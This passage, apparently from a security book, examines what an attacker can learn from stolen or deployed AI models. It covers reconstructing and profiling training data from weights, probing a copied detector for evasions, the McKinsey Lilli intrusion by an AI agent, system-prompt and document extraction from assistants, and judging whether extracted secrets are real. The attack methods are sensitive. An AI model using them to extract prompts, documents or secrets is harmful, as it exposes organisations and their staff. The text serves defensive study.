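Their method uses the fact that each training document pushes the weights in a particular direction. For every public document, the attacker calculates the push it would give the base model. They then look for a set of documents whose combined push points from the base model towards the stolen one. If *u*(*x*) is the push from document *x*, they choose the set that makes this sum as large as possible:

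sum of *u*(*x*) · (stolen weights − base weights)

The dot product makes a push count for more the better it lines up with the difference between the models. Choosing the best documents one at a time tends to produce near-duplicates, so the method accounts for the documents already in the set. It also uses blends of the two models to stand in for the training stages the attacker never saw.

Morris and colleagues first tried this on classifiers built from GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights. They selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, had the fine-tuned model label them, and trained a new model on the labelled passages. The table shows the new models' accuracy.

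| What the classifier sorts | Random passages | Selected passages | The real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia entries, 14 topics | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, 2 verdicts | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The selected Wikipedia passages were good substitutes for the news articles and weaker ones for the other two data sets. The method chooses from text the attacker already has, so it cannot reconstruct a private ticket or a password that appears nowhere else.

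In a second test, on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, the selected text was a useful substitute for the real training data but not a copy of it. The larger model's perplexity (lower is better) was 3.3 after training on random text, 2.3 on selected text and 2.0 on the real data. But by the researchers' measures of wording and meaning, the selected text was hardly any closer to the real data than the random text was.

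The attacker also has to guess what kind of text to search. For the news classifier, Morris and colleagues reached 79% accuracy by selecting passages from Wikipedia, but only 36% by selecting from film reviews. There may be no public text that closely resembles a company's tickets.

The greater risk to the support desk comes from a thief who already has some of its documents. When the researchers mixed the real training data into the pool, the selected set became more like the original as the real data's share rose from about 10% to about 90%. They suggest that an attacker may be able to find real training data this way. A randomly selected set would also have become more like the original as that share rose, so this is weak evidence that the method can pick out the real records. If it can, someone with a mixed pile of stolen files could use the weights to work out which ones the company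 chose for training.

### Estimating the mixture of training data

The weights can also help an attacker estimate how much of the training data fell into each of several categories. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to do this without having the model generate any text, so it could work on classifiers, which output labels rather than records an attacker could count.

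WARP also starts from the push that an example gives the weights. The attacker makes 15 blends of the base model and the stolen model, ranging from mostly base to mostly stolen:

blend = (1 − *a*) × base weights + *a* × stolen weights, with *a* between 0 and 1

For each blend, the attacker takes examples from known categories and calculates how strongly training on each one would push the blend towards the stolen model. If examples of invoice fraud push it that way more strongly than examples of password theft, the company probably trained on more invoice fraud. The attacker averages the results for each category and converts them into estimated shares of the training data, using either a fixed formula or a small neural network. To train the network, they need their own models trained on known mixtures, like the shadow models used in property inference.

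The researchers tested this on BERT and GPT-2 Small, models from 2018 and 2019 with little more than 100 million weights each. They fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of each of four public text collections, such as a set of news articles on four topics.

The table shows the average error in the estimated share of a category, where 0.10 means ten percentage points. Guessing equal shares makes no use of the model. The third row uses a form of membership inference that measures how much fine-tuning improved the model's handling of each known example. The WARP rows give the best result from several ways of blending the models.

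| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| WARP with a fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| Checking individual examples | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

On BERT, the full method's error was about 70% lower than that of a blind guess, which is enough to tell a common category from a rare one, but on GPT-2 it was only about a third lower. For a collection of questions in ten categories, its error on GPT-2 was 0.064, barely better than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares. Checking individual examples did better on BERT than WARP's fixed formula, but the researchers tuned that check for the best accuracy, which a real attacker could not easily do.

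In the WARP experiments, the attacker also had a lot of help. Huang, Goyal and colleagues supplied 2,500 examples from the same source as the training data, each labelled with the correct category. The network also needed 32 models fine-tuned on known mixtures from that source. To learn what share of the support desk's tickets concerned failed updates, a thief would need thousands of sorted tickets from the same desk, or would have to hope that another company's were similar enough. The experiments did not test whether data from a different source would work. The researchers also leave open whether the method works on today's large language models, which are trained in several stages on many kinds of data.

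If the stolen model writes text, the attacker will usually do better to generate records and count them, since this requires no data similar to the training data. WARP is more of a concern for the company's email detector, if the detector is a small model like BERT. A thief with a good collection of scam emails sorted by type might be able to estimate which kinds of attack the detector had seen least during training.

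### Testing a copied detector in private

An attacker usually cares more about what a detector misses than about how it was trained. Someone with a copy of a fraud, spam or malware detector can find out what it misses by trying examples on it.

Suppose the company's email model misses 2% of the versions of a fake invoice. An attacker who sends different versions will need about 50 attempts on average to get one through, and the other 49 will alert the security team. An attacker with a copy of the model can test 10,000 versions in private, find about 200 that pass, and send one of those, so the first fake invoice the company receives may get through.

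The weights also make the search faster. Most detectors calculate a score and block anything above a limit. With the weights, an attacker can see the score and calculate how each small change to a message would affect it, instead of making changes at random. The company may store the limit in separate settings that the attacker doesn't have, but the attacker can then choose messages with very low scores.

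In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that Proofpoint's email filter was adding its scores to the headers of each message. They trained an imitation of the filter on these scores, then used what they learned from it to design emails that the real filter would score more favourably. They did this without Proofpoint's weights, which shows that even an approximate copy of a model can be useful to an attacker.

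In the same year, Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, studied a malware detector made by Cylance. The product ran on customers' computers, so the researchers could examine it without breaking into anything. They found that the model gave too much weight to certain features of harmless software, and they used this to make many known malicious programs pass as safe. Cylance replied that the technique got past one component of its product and was not a universal bypass, and it announced a fix.

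Both cases were research demonstrations from seven years ago. They show that someone who studies a detector in private can learn what it misses. They don't show how often this would work against a model that a company trained in 2026.

The usefulness of a copied detector depends on what it examines. An attacker can reword an email freely, but changes to a malicious program must leave it working. A fraud model may rely on a customer's payment history, which the attacker can't rewrite. Fraud and malware detectors also often need other software to convert each payment or file into numbers they can process. A thief who has the weights but not that software may be unable to test anything until they rebuild it.

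A message that gets past the stolen copy of the detector may still fail against the company, which may also check the sender's address, scan links and require a second person to approve large payments. The company may have retrained the detector since the theft, although a new version trained on mostly the same emails could easily miss many of the same cases.

The owner can check this by running the same search on its own copy of the stolen version. If it finds 200 fake invoices that the old detector misses, and the retrained one still misses 150 of them, retraining has done little to make the stolen copy less useful to the thief.

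## Instructions, documents and logs connected to the model

Much of what a deployed assistant can disclose is stored outside its weights. The support desk's assistant also relies on a system prompt, manuals, recovery plans and stored conversations. An intruder who reaches these can read them as ordinary text, without extracting anything from the model.

### One question, from prompt to log

Suppose a payroll employee asks how long salaries would be delayed if the payroll server failed. To find relevant passages, the software converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the embeddings of passages from the company's documents. It puts the closest matches, perhaps including a page of the recovery plan, after the system prompt, and the model writes an answer. The software then saves the question and answer in a log, often with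 the passages.

| Step | What an intruder could read | What should stop them |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's rules, and any password or key a developer put there | Nothing reliable, if they can chat with the assistant, so the prompt should contain no secrets |
| Search | Every document in the collection, if they reach the store itself | A login for the store, and a check on which documents this employee may open |
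| Model's input | The passages the search selected | The same check, made before the search |
| Answer | Facts from those passages, in any wording | A check that everyone in the conversation may read the sources |
| Log | The past questions and answers of all staff | Access for a few named people, and automatic deletion |

The payroll employee probably isn't allowed to open the recovery plan. If the search ignores permissions, the employee could learn from the answer that the backups are on the same network as the server. Bhatt and colleagues argue that when several people share a conversation, the software has to check the permissions of all of them.

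### The intrusion into McKinsey's assistant

An outsider reached most of this material at once in Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up, directed an AI agent at Lilli without giving it a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says the agent could read and change Lilli's main database within two hours. By CodeWall's count, the agent had access to 46.5 million plain-text chat messages, 57,000 user accounts, 95 sets of system prompts and model settings, and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searched.

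The agent found public documentation for more than 200 entry points to Lilli's software, 22 of which required no login. One of these saved users' searches. The software handled the text of each search safely, but it copied the names of the data fields straight into its database commands, so an outsider could disguise a command as a field name. This ordinary database flaw allows a form of SQL injection, a type of attack that is decades old. CodeWall says McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw in more than two years of use.

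Accounts differ on whether the intrusion exposed 728,000 files or only their names. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that it exposed the files. The Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* described a list of file names and cited a person close to McKinsey, who said the files were stored separately and "never at risk". CodeWall's own account lists the files and mentions download addresses, but does not show that the agent opened any files. The names alone could still be revealing, for example if one contained a client's name and the word "merger".

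McKinsey said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. According to CodeWall's timeline, it alerted McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the next day.

*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, judges the flaw credible but the scale unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and did not distinguish the data its agent could have reached from the data it read or copied. It also sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. Both companies could be right. If staff discussed clients in the chats, as CodeWall says, an agent that stopped after reading a few messages could have had access to client information without seeing any.

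CodeWall's agent could also have changed the system prompts, which were in the same database. An attacker might have used this to make Lilli include confidential information in answers that consultants would send to clients. CodeWall says such a change would leave no trace, but the commentary points out that this depends on which changes the database logs.

### What a log of questions reveals

People mostly ask an assistant about things they don't know or can't get to work, so a log of their questions comes close to listing the organisation's difficulties. Forty support-desk questions in one week about recovering lost files could mean that a storage system is failing. If a technician asks whether a newly published flaw affects a particular old firewall, the company probably still uses that firewall. A manager who asks how much notice a redundancy requires may be planning one. CodeWall says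 its agent could read individual employees' search histories, which showed what they were working on.

An intruder with the log can count how often a subject comes up instead of using property inference. The log also has dates, so they can see when complaints about overtime began to rise, and usually names, so they can see who is complaining. The counts can mislead, since one worried employee can ask the same question ten times, and they miss problems nobody asks about, such as a forgotten server.

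Logs also contain copies of documents. If the assistant quoted the recovery plan, the quotation stays in the log even after the company restricts access to the plan. So the company should restrict the log at least as tightly as the most sensitive document the assistant can search.

If an assistant's logs have no password, people can read them without attacking the assistant. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes both the Lilli intrusion and a discovery at Sears Home Services, an American repair company. A researcher found three unprotected databases with 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's customer-service assistants. Some recordings had continued after the call ended and picked up sounds from the customer's home.

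### How often system prompts leak

An outsider who can only chat with an assistant can usually get it to reveal its system prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 live applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. The researchers tried a set of published attack prompts on each application and sent each prompt ten times. In all, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their system prompts, and the rate on each platform was between 81% and 93.5%.

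The researchers could not see the real prompts, so they asked the developers to confirm leaks where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the application gave much the same text at least seven times out of ten and two researchers agreed. A model could in principle invent the same instructions repeatedly, so the true leak rate may be a little lower.

The contents of the leaked prompts matter more than their number. All of them revealed how the application worked, but only 1.6%, or about 17, contained access secrets such as API keys. In one case, the developer of a popular travel planner had put the key for a mapping service into the prompt. Another 4.7% exposed material from connected documents. These applications were on public platforms, so the shares could be quite different for companies' internal assistants.

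Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested models instead of finished applications. They put a random 16-character code into the system prompt of each of 363 models, with an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code. It succeeded with 296 models, about 86% of those that could be tested. Another 50 did not reveal the code, and 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio.

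A single disclosure counted as a success, and the agent kept trying new approaches on the models that resisted. The result therefore shows that most models can fail, not that they fail on most attempts. The code was also meaningless, and some models might guard a string more carefully if the prompt described it as a database password, though the researchers did not test this.

Serpa and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to system prompt leakage. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its best attack on Meta's Llama 3 recovered about 99% of short system prompts and 92% of long ones. A company should assume that anyone who can use its assistant can read the system prompt.

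### Why an instruction is not access control

Instructions to keep a prompt secret often fail. About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts in Yang and colleagues' study had such instructions. The researchers did not report how many of the applications that kept their prompts secret also had them, so the figure doesn't show whether the instructions make leaks any less likely.

*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) states, "Prompts describe intent; they do not enforce authority." A file server sends nothing when it refuses a request, but when a developer tells a model to keep a password secret, the password is still in the model's input. The instruction only makes the model less likely to repeat the password, and the user's message, which is in the same input, can make it more likely again.

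An instruction that usually works still gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If it stops 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Yang and colleagues studied the internal workings of three small open models when a secrecy instruction fails. A language model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that affects how much that token influences the next one. In successful attacks, the models gave less attention to the secrecy instruction and more to the attacker's message, often from the first token of the answer. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the instruction and the message compete for influence.

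The same researchers compared ways of protecting a prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding extra instructions or decoy text left leakage scores of 5.6 to 7.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Replacing the readable prompt with learned numbers cut the score to 1.1, but the quality of ordinary answers fell from above 7 out of 10 to between 4.4 and 5.3. Yang and colleagues report that their method, which adds learned numbers to strengthen the secrecy instruction, protects the prompt about as well and keeps the assistant more useful. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so a company using someone else's model through an API usually can't apply them.

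It is simpler to keep sensitive information out of the prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes software security standards, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. If the support assistant needs a password to look up a ticket, the program that performs the lookup should hold the password and give the model only the result.

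Asking a model to decide who may read what has the same weakness. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites earlier tests in which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules applied at once. *ARBITER* (2025) describes an AI filter that restricted access to documents by job role with 85% accuracy. Current models would probably do better, but a company already has an exact list of who may open each file, so it doesn't need a model to decide.

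### How documents leak through answers

Someone with an employee's login can use the assistant to copy much of a document collection without opening a file. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks on four collections, including the Enron emails and a set of medical conversations. It measured how many different documents an attack retrieved as a share of all the search results it received. A high share means the attacker wastes few questions on documents they already have.

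The best attack scored 61% when the system had no defence. It used unnatural text designed to reach new parts of the collection, so it often retrieved documents that had little to do with the question. When the researchers made the search drop such weak matches, the score fell to 24%. An attack that used ordinary-sounding questions got past this defence, and its score rose from 25% to 31%. The defence also reduces the total number of results, so the higher score does not mean the attack retrieved more documents.

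Ordinary-sounding questions also got past a filter that used an AI model to reject suspicious requests. A stricter matching rule stopped nearly all the attacks, but then employees' searches missed many of the documents they needed. The company can instead limit how many questions each account may ask, and look for accounts that work through one subject after another.

Blocking quotations does not protect the facts in a document. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, built a test system with 192 documents and a filter that removed even short passages copied from protected ones. The filter stopped all long quotations, but an attacker who adapted each question to the previous answer still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts within three questions, compared with 3.3% after one. The documents were encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers, so the model might already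 have known some of the facts, but the rise shows that a test with a single question can miss most of what an attacker could recover. At the support desk, such a filter would block a paragraph copied from the recovery plan but let through the statement that the backups share a network with the servers.

### Checking permissions before the search

The assistant can't reveal a document in an answer if the document never enters its input. *Protection Is Not One Event*, mainly a survey of 118 papers on protecting connected documents, finds that the timing of permission checks makes a large difference. In one of those papers, by Namboothiri (2026), a system that searched first and checked permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of test queries. In another test, leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries when the database applied the permissions itself.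 That is a difference of about two queries, so it is weak evidence. The better argument for this design is that the search never considers documents the user isn't allowed to see.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to control which documents reach the model. The easiest to build searches everything and then removes what the user isn't allowed to see, but if that filter fails, nothing else keeps the text from the model. A safer one labels each passage with who may read it and searches only the permitted passages. The strongest keeps separate stores for separate groups, but requires duplicating shared documents and combining results from several searches. The insurance company in the book's example uses labels, a second check after the search, and a separate store for its most restricted documents.

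The support desk could do much the same. Its manuals could go into a general store, and its network diagrams and recovery plans into one that only the infrastructure team's assistant can search. Permission checks in the assistant's search would not have stopped CodeWall's agent, which bypassed the assistant and reached a database directly. Separate stores also help against this kind of intruder, provided each store has its own login.

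Checking permissions before the search should not make the assistant less useful to authorised users. If the software instead picks the five best matches and then removes three forbidden ones, the employee gets an answer based on only two passages. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) applies permissions before ranking the results, and forbidden items did not displace permitted ones in any of its 10,000 test histories.

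But the labels have to be right. Liu and colleagues removed the labels from 12.5% of documents and had the system treat unlabelled ones as open. The system had blocked unauthorised documents when the labels were complete, but now it copied text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed is safer, although employees will complain about missing documents until somebody labels them.

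Whether a user may access a document should not depend on how they phrase a request. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate in front of the model that checks the user's role and their relationship to the document against fixed rules. The gate does not use the text of the question, so an attacker cannot gain access by rewording it.

The company also has to protect the embeddings. They look like meaningless numbers, but Liu and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct passages of the original text from them, and a study in which deleted passages remained recoverable until the owner rebuilt the search index. If the support desk removes an old network diagram from its collection, it should check that the diagram is also gone from the index.

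### Keeping conversations for less time

Deleting old conversations limits what an intruder can read. CodeWall says Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month. If each prompt had one answer, that would be about a million messages a month, so deleting them after 30 days would have left roughly 2% of the 46.5 million messages. Those could still reveal a lot about current work, but not about years of past problems.

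The company could delete the text of conversations after a few weeks but keep a shorter record for longer, showing which account asked each question, when, and which documents the search returned. Someone investigating a misused account could then still see, for example, that it had retrieved 900 documents in one night, even after the text of its questions had been deleted.

The time limit on keeping conversations has to cover every copy. Developers often save conversations elsewhere to measure quality or train the next model, and Notion lost a separate copy in the Fireworks AI breaches. The company should also remove passwords before it saves a conversation, since employees will paste them into the assistant even if company policy forbids it.

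### Theft of the weights alone

A thief who copies only the weights gets none of this content unless the company trained the model on it. According to The Stack, McKinsey used general models from OpenAI to prepare Lilli's documents for searching. Someone who stole the weights of those models would not gain access to the 46.5 million messages unless OpenAI or McKinsey had used them for training.

Companies can easily remove this separation without noticing. If the support desk trains its next model on a year of conversations with the assistant, the training data will include employees' questions and any passages the assistant quoted from the recovery plan. Deleting the log afterwards does not remove that information from the weights. Some newer systems convert documents into small sets of additional weights instead of adding their text to the input. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker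 can try to reconstruct the documents from those weights.

For exact facts, losing the connected material is usually worse than losing the weights, as is also true of training files. Someone who reads the recovery plan in the document store knows that it is genuine and can see when the company last changed it. If they extracted a similar description from stolen weights, they would have to work out whether it came from the training data or was fabricated.

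## Telling a true disclosure from an invented one

Suppose someone asks the support desk's model which software version the company's firewall runs, and it answers "7.2.4". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model memorised that version from a ticket, inferred it from other tickets about the firewall or from general knowledge of which versions are common, or invented it. A language model can invent a version because it produces a likely continuation even when nothing in its training bears on the question.

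| Source of the answer | Do the company's records contain it? | Would a model without those records give it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised from a record | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if the record was right and is still current |
| Inferred from the company's records | Not in so many words | Rarely | Perhaps |
| Inferred from general knowledge or the question | Only by coincidence | Often | Perhaps |
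| Invented | Only by coincidence | Occasionally | Only by luck |

The owner can investigate all three columns. A thief doesn't have the records and usually can't inspect the firewall, so they can investigate only the middle column.

### Comparing the model with a control

An auditor fills in the middle column by putting the same questions to the company's model and to a control that the company never trained on its private data. Only the difference between their results is evidence of what the private data added.

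Batan Arachchige and colleagues recovered 19% of port numbers from one of their models, but reported no control. Suppose a control had recovered 15% from the same openings. Training on the private data would then account for only four percentage points, and a thief could have guessed the rest with a public model.

An auditor needs a large test to detect a small difference. If the auditor tried 1,000 port numbers, the margin of error on the difference would be about three points, so the true effect of training would probably be between one and seven points. With only 100, a four-point difference could easily be chance. The auditor should also list the ports that only the company's model produced, because an unusual number on that list is much stronger evidence of a leak than a common one.

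A second copy of the base model, fine-tuned on the same tickets with the secrets replaced by made-up ones, is a better control than the base model itself. The base model is the easiest control to use, but it has never learned to write like a technician, so it might respond to an opening with general advice and no port number. That would make the effect of the private data look too large.

*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formal version of this test, called counterfactual memorisation. For a record *x*, it is

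average performance on *x* of models trained with *x* − average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*

Averaging over many models removes chance differences between training runs, but few companies would pay for that. The support desk could instead split its tickets into two halves, train one model on each, and use each model as the control for the other's tickets. It would have to keep all the tickets containing a given password in the same half, or both models would learn it.

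A thief can run a simpler version of the test by comparing the fine-tuned model with the public base model, but the result is harder to interpret. If the company names its servers after rivers, the fine-tuned model may output "THAMES-04", a name the base model would never produce, even though no such server exists. The difference shows only that the private data influenced the output.

### Why long passages are better evidence than short ones

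Controls have worked well in research on whether public models memorised books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used passages from copyrighted books to test Phi 4, a model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. As a second control, they tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models' training. In both cases, the only passages that counted as extracted were copyright notices, publishers' addresses, famous quotations and similar text that appears in many places.

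The models had to continue each passage word for word for 50 tokens, which is very hard to do by luck. The researchers divided one of the new books, a novel, into about 62,000 overlapping passages. Apart from the widely copied text, every passage had less than a one in a quadrillion chance of being reproduced this way. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found a similar contrast. When it always chose the most likely next token, the largest Llama 2 model reproduced 7% of passages from *The Great Gatsby* but none of 10,457 passages from a control book.

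A long, unusual passage that matches a private record is strong evidence of a leak even without a control, unlike a matching port number, software version or popular product name, which a model could produce by chance.

### Answers that the question gives away

An auditor's prompt can contain most of the answer. If it includes an employee's name and the company's domain, a model can often work out the email address, because most companies build addresses in the same few ways.

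In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three multilingual models the text that came before email addresses and phone numbers in their training data, and scored how much of each value already appeared in that text. The largest model reproduced 527 email addresses, about 1% of those tested. Their overlap with the prompt averaged 90%, compared with 50% for the addresses it failed to reproduce. Many of the phone numbers it got right followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

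When Luo and colleagues counted only values with little overlap, recovery fell almost to zero. The models could also reconstruct details they had never been trained on if the prompt gave strong enough cues. The researchers conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated how much personal data models leak.

However, their models had learned from general web text, and they did not test fine-tuning. Noor and colleagues showed that cues cannot fully explain what a model reproduces after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B with the same 50 planted secrets, changing only how often each one appeared. The model reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. The prompts gave the same cues each time, so the increase must have come from the repetition.

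If the support desk's model answers "PAY-SRV-03" to a question that mentions "PAY-SRV-02", it may have guessed the name by adding one to the number. The auditor should repeat the question without mentioning "PAY-SRV-02".

### Exact text that was not in the training data

Even a word-for-word match does not prove that the training data contained that exact text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that each model could complete when given the first half (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025). They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages.

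The researchers then deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage. About 1% of the passages survived, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers had earlier searched the training data for a random sample of the passages that survived the weaker filter, and found near-copies of every one. They saw no sign that a model had composed a passage independently. Widely copied text is common in such tests. For example, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the passages a small open model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

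Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They made many damaged versions of a recent text of about 1,000 characters, each with different tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights could reproduce the original after fine-tuning on versions with about half the tokens replaced, though it had never received the original intact. Fine-tuning on a set of tickets that each hide a different part of the same configuration file might have a similar effect.

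Given these results, a model's ability to recite a text is weaker evidence that it trained on that text. A safer claim is that it trained on the text, on near-copies of it, or on a pattern that makes it predictable. The distinction matters in a dispute over whose data a supplier used, but much less to an owner trying to protect a password, because the password is equally exposed whichever copy the model learned it from.

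If the model outputs a configuration setting and no ticket contains that exact text, the auditor should search the owner's records for misspelt, shortened and partly redacted versions before deciding that the model invented it.

### Ranking candidates by membership inference

A thief cannot search the training data, but can try to judge from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in it. This is called membership inference. The simplest method relies on models usually giving higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The thief generates several possible endings for a ticket, checks the probability the model gives each one, and keeps the most probable.

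In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (December 2025), Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine tested whether more elaborate methods do better than choosing the ending the model rates likeliest. They gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, the first halves of 1,000 passages from its training data and generated 20 candidate endings for each. Choosing the likeliest ending gave the true one 50.8% of the time. The best of ten other methods raised this to 51.0%.

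Nearly half of the chosen endings were wrong, even though the test used passages picked to be fairly easy to extract. Extraction worked better on larger models, and about 71% of the endings chosen for GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, were correct. Even with larger models, elaborate ranking added almost nothing.

Membership inference was more useful for deciding whether to believe the chosen ending. The best method compared how likely the ending was after its true opening with how likely it was on its own, since a memorised ending should depend strongly on what came before it. With the limit set to accept 5% of wrong endings, it accepted 40.9% of the right ones, compared with 37.2% using the model's probability alone. To keep 95% of the right endings, it had to accept 42% of the wrong ones.

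Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on emails from Enron, including 2,000 that contained phone numbers. Given the text before each number, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 34% of the numbers from emails that appeared once in the training data and 74% of those from emails that appeared five times. When the researchers compared a correct number with an incorrect one that the model had also produced, the model had given the correct one a higher probability about 91% of the time. A thief who has the text that came before a number can therefore often tell whether the model's answer is real or invented.

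The recovery rates are less certain. Noor and colleagues recovered only 16% of secrets that appeared five times, using the same base model. Al Sahili and colleagues' learning rate was 20 times higher, which probably explains part of the gap. Real people's phone numbers can also recur in many of their emails, so a number from an email that appeared once may have occurred elsewhere in the training set. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the base models may already have learned some of the numbers. This test also needed a control, but the researchers did not report how many numbers the base models produced before fine-tuning.

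A low membership score is a poor reason to leave a password unchanged. Noor and colleagues compared their planted secrets with 1,000 similar ones that they had kept out of training. In some models, one method scored a trained secret above an untrained one more than 96% of the time. But when they used that method to predict which trained secrets the models would reproduce, it was right in only 54% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Exposure scores were right in 69%.

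### Why most accepted candidates can be false

Suppose a thief extracts 1,000 possible passwords from the support desk's model, and five are real. The checker accepts 80% of real passwords and wrongly accepts 1% of false ones. It will accept four of the five real passwords and about ten of the 995 false ones, so only four of the roughly 14 accepted passwords, or 29%, are real.

The checker has still helped the thief by cutting the list from 1,000 passwords to 14. But a thief who knew only that it rejects 99% of false passwords might wrongly conclude that each one it accepted was almost certainly real.

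The best method in Al Sahili and colleagues' main test would do much worse on the same list.

| Checker | Real passwords accepted | False passwords accepted | Share of accepted passwords that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of real and 1% of false | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Accepts 41% of real and 5% of false | 2 | 50 | 4% |

In the researchers' test, where about half the candidates were right, the second checker would have produced a list that was about 89% correct. The checker's value to a thief therefore depends on how many candidates are real, which the thief doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues' attack on access keys had the same problem, since only about 2% of the OpenAI keys left after filtering were real.

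The thief has to try the passwords to find out which are real, and a login page may lock an account after a few failures. Some claims are harder to check. For example, the thief might have to break into the servers' network first to confirm that the backups are on it too.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Another check is to ask the same question many times. If the model gives a different firewall version each time, it is probably guessing. If it answers "7.2.4" 19 times out of 20, it strongly favours that version, but the reason could be a memorised ticket, a common default or a mistaken association. Huang and colleagues' models, for example, gave much the same share of women whatever the true figure was.

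If the software always selects the model's most likely token, even an invented answer will repeat exactly, so agreement between repeated answers is no evidence that a disclosure is true. When the answers differ, one of them may still be real, because a model may produce a real password only rarely.

Long answers are more informative. If a model is inventing a 1,000-token text and has a 99% chance of repeating each token from its last answer, the two answers will match in full only about once in 23,000 attempts. If they match repeatedly, the model has probably stored the text, although the text could still contain false statements.

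### The character document in Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss extracted a long internal document from Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 using only conversation. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces Weiss's explanation and Anthropic's response in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025).

Weiss had been trying to extract the model's system prompt, and was used to Claude models inventing parts of it. This time the model sometimes included a section called "soul_overview", which seemed unusually specific. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only change was one missing parenthetical remark. The full text he recovered was about 14,000 tokens long and covered the model's character, ethics and view of itself, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*.

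Willison held off reporting the document because nobody had confirmed it. Then Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote that it was "based on a real document" and that the company had trained Claude on it. She added that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful to the underlying document." The model had also learned the Anthropic staff's nickname for the text, the "soul doc".

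Anthropic published the full document in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times that of Weiss's text. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, so the difference in length does not mean that Weiss had missed more than half of the original. For the same reason, the published version can't be used to calculate an exact error rate for the extraction.

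This is much better evidence than a test on a small research model, since an outsider with text-only access recovered a genuine internal document from a leading commercial product. But Anthropic had deliberately used the document to shape the model's behaviour, so we can infer little from the case about the chance of recovering a file that appears once among thousands of tickets. The repeated answers gave Weiss good reason to investigate, but it took Anthropic to confirm that the document was real, and a thief can't expect the same help from the company whose model was stolen.

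### When an unverified answer can still do harm

An attacker can act on a guess if it is easy to check. Fourteen possible passwords are few enough to try over several days without locking an account. If the model keeps naming the payroll server as out of date, the attacker may probe that server first, and will waste little effort if the answer was wrong.

A false detail can also help an attacker get a true one. Someone who calls the support desk and names the right remote-access product will sound like a colleague even if they give the wrong version number, and a helpful technician may tell them the right one.

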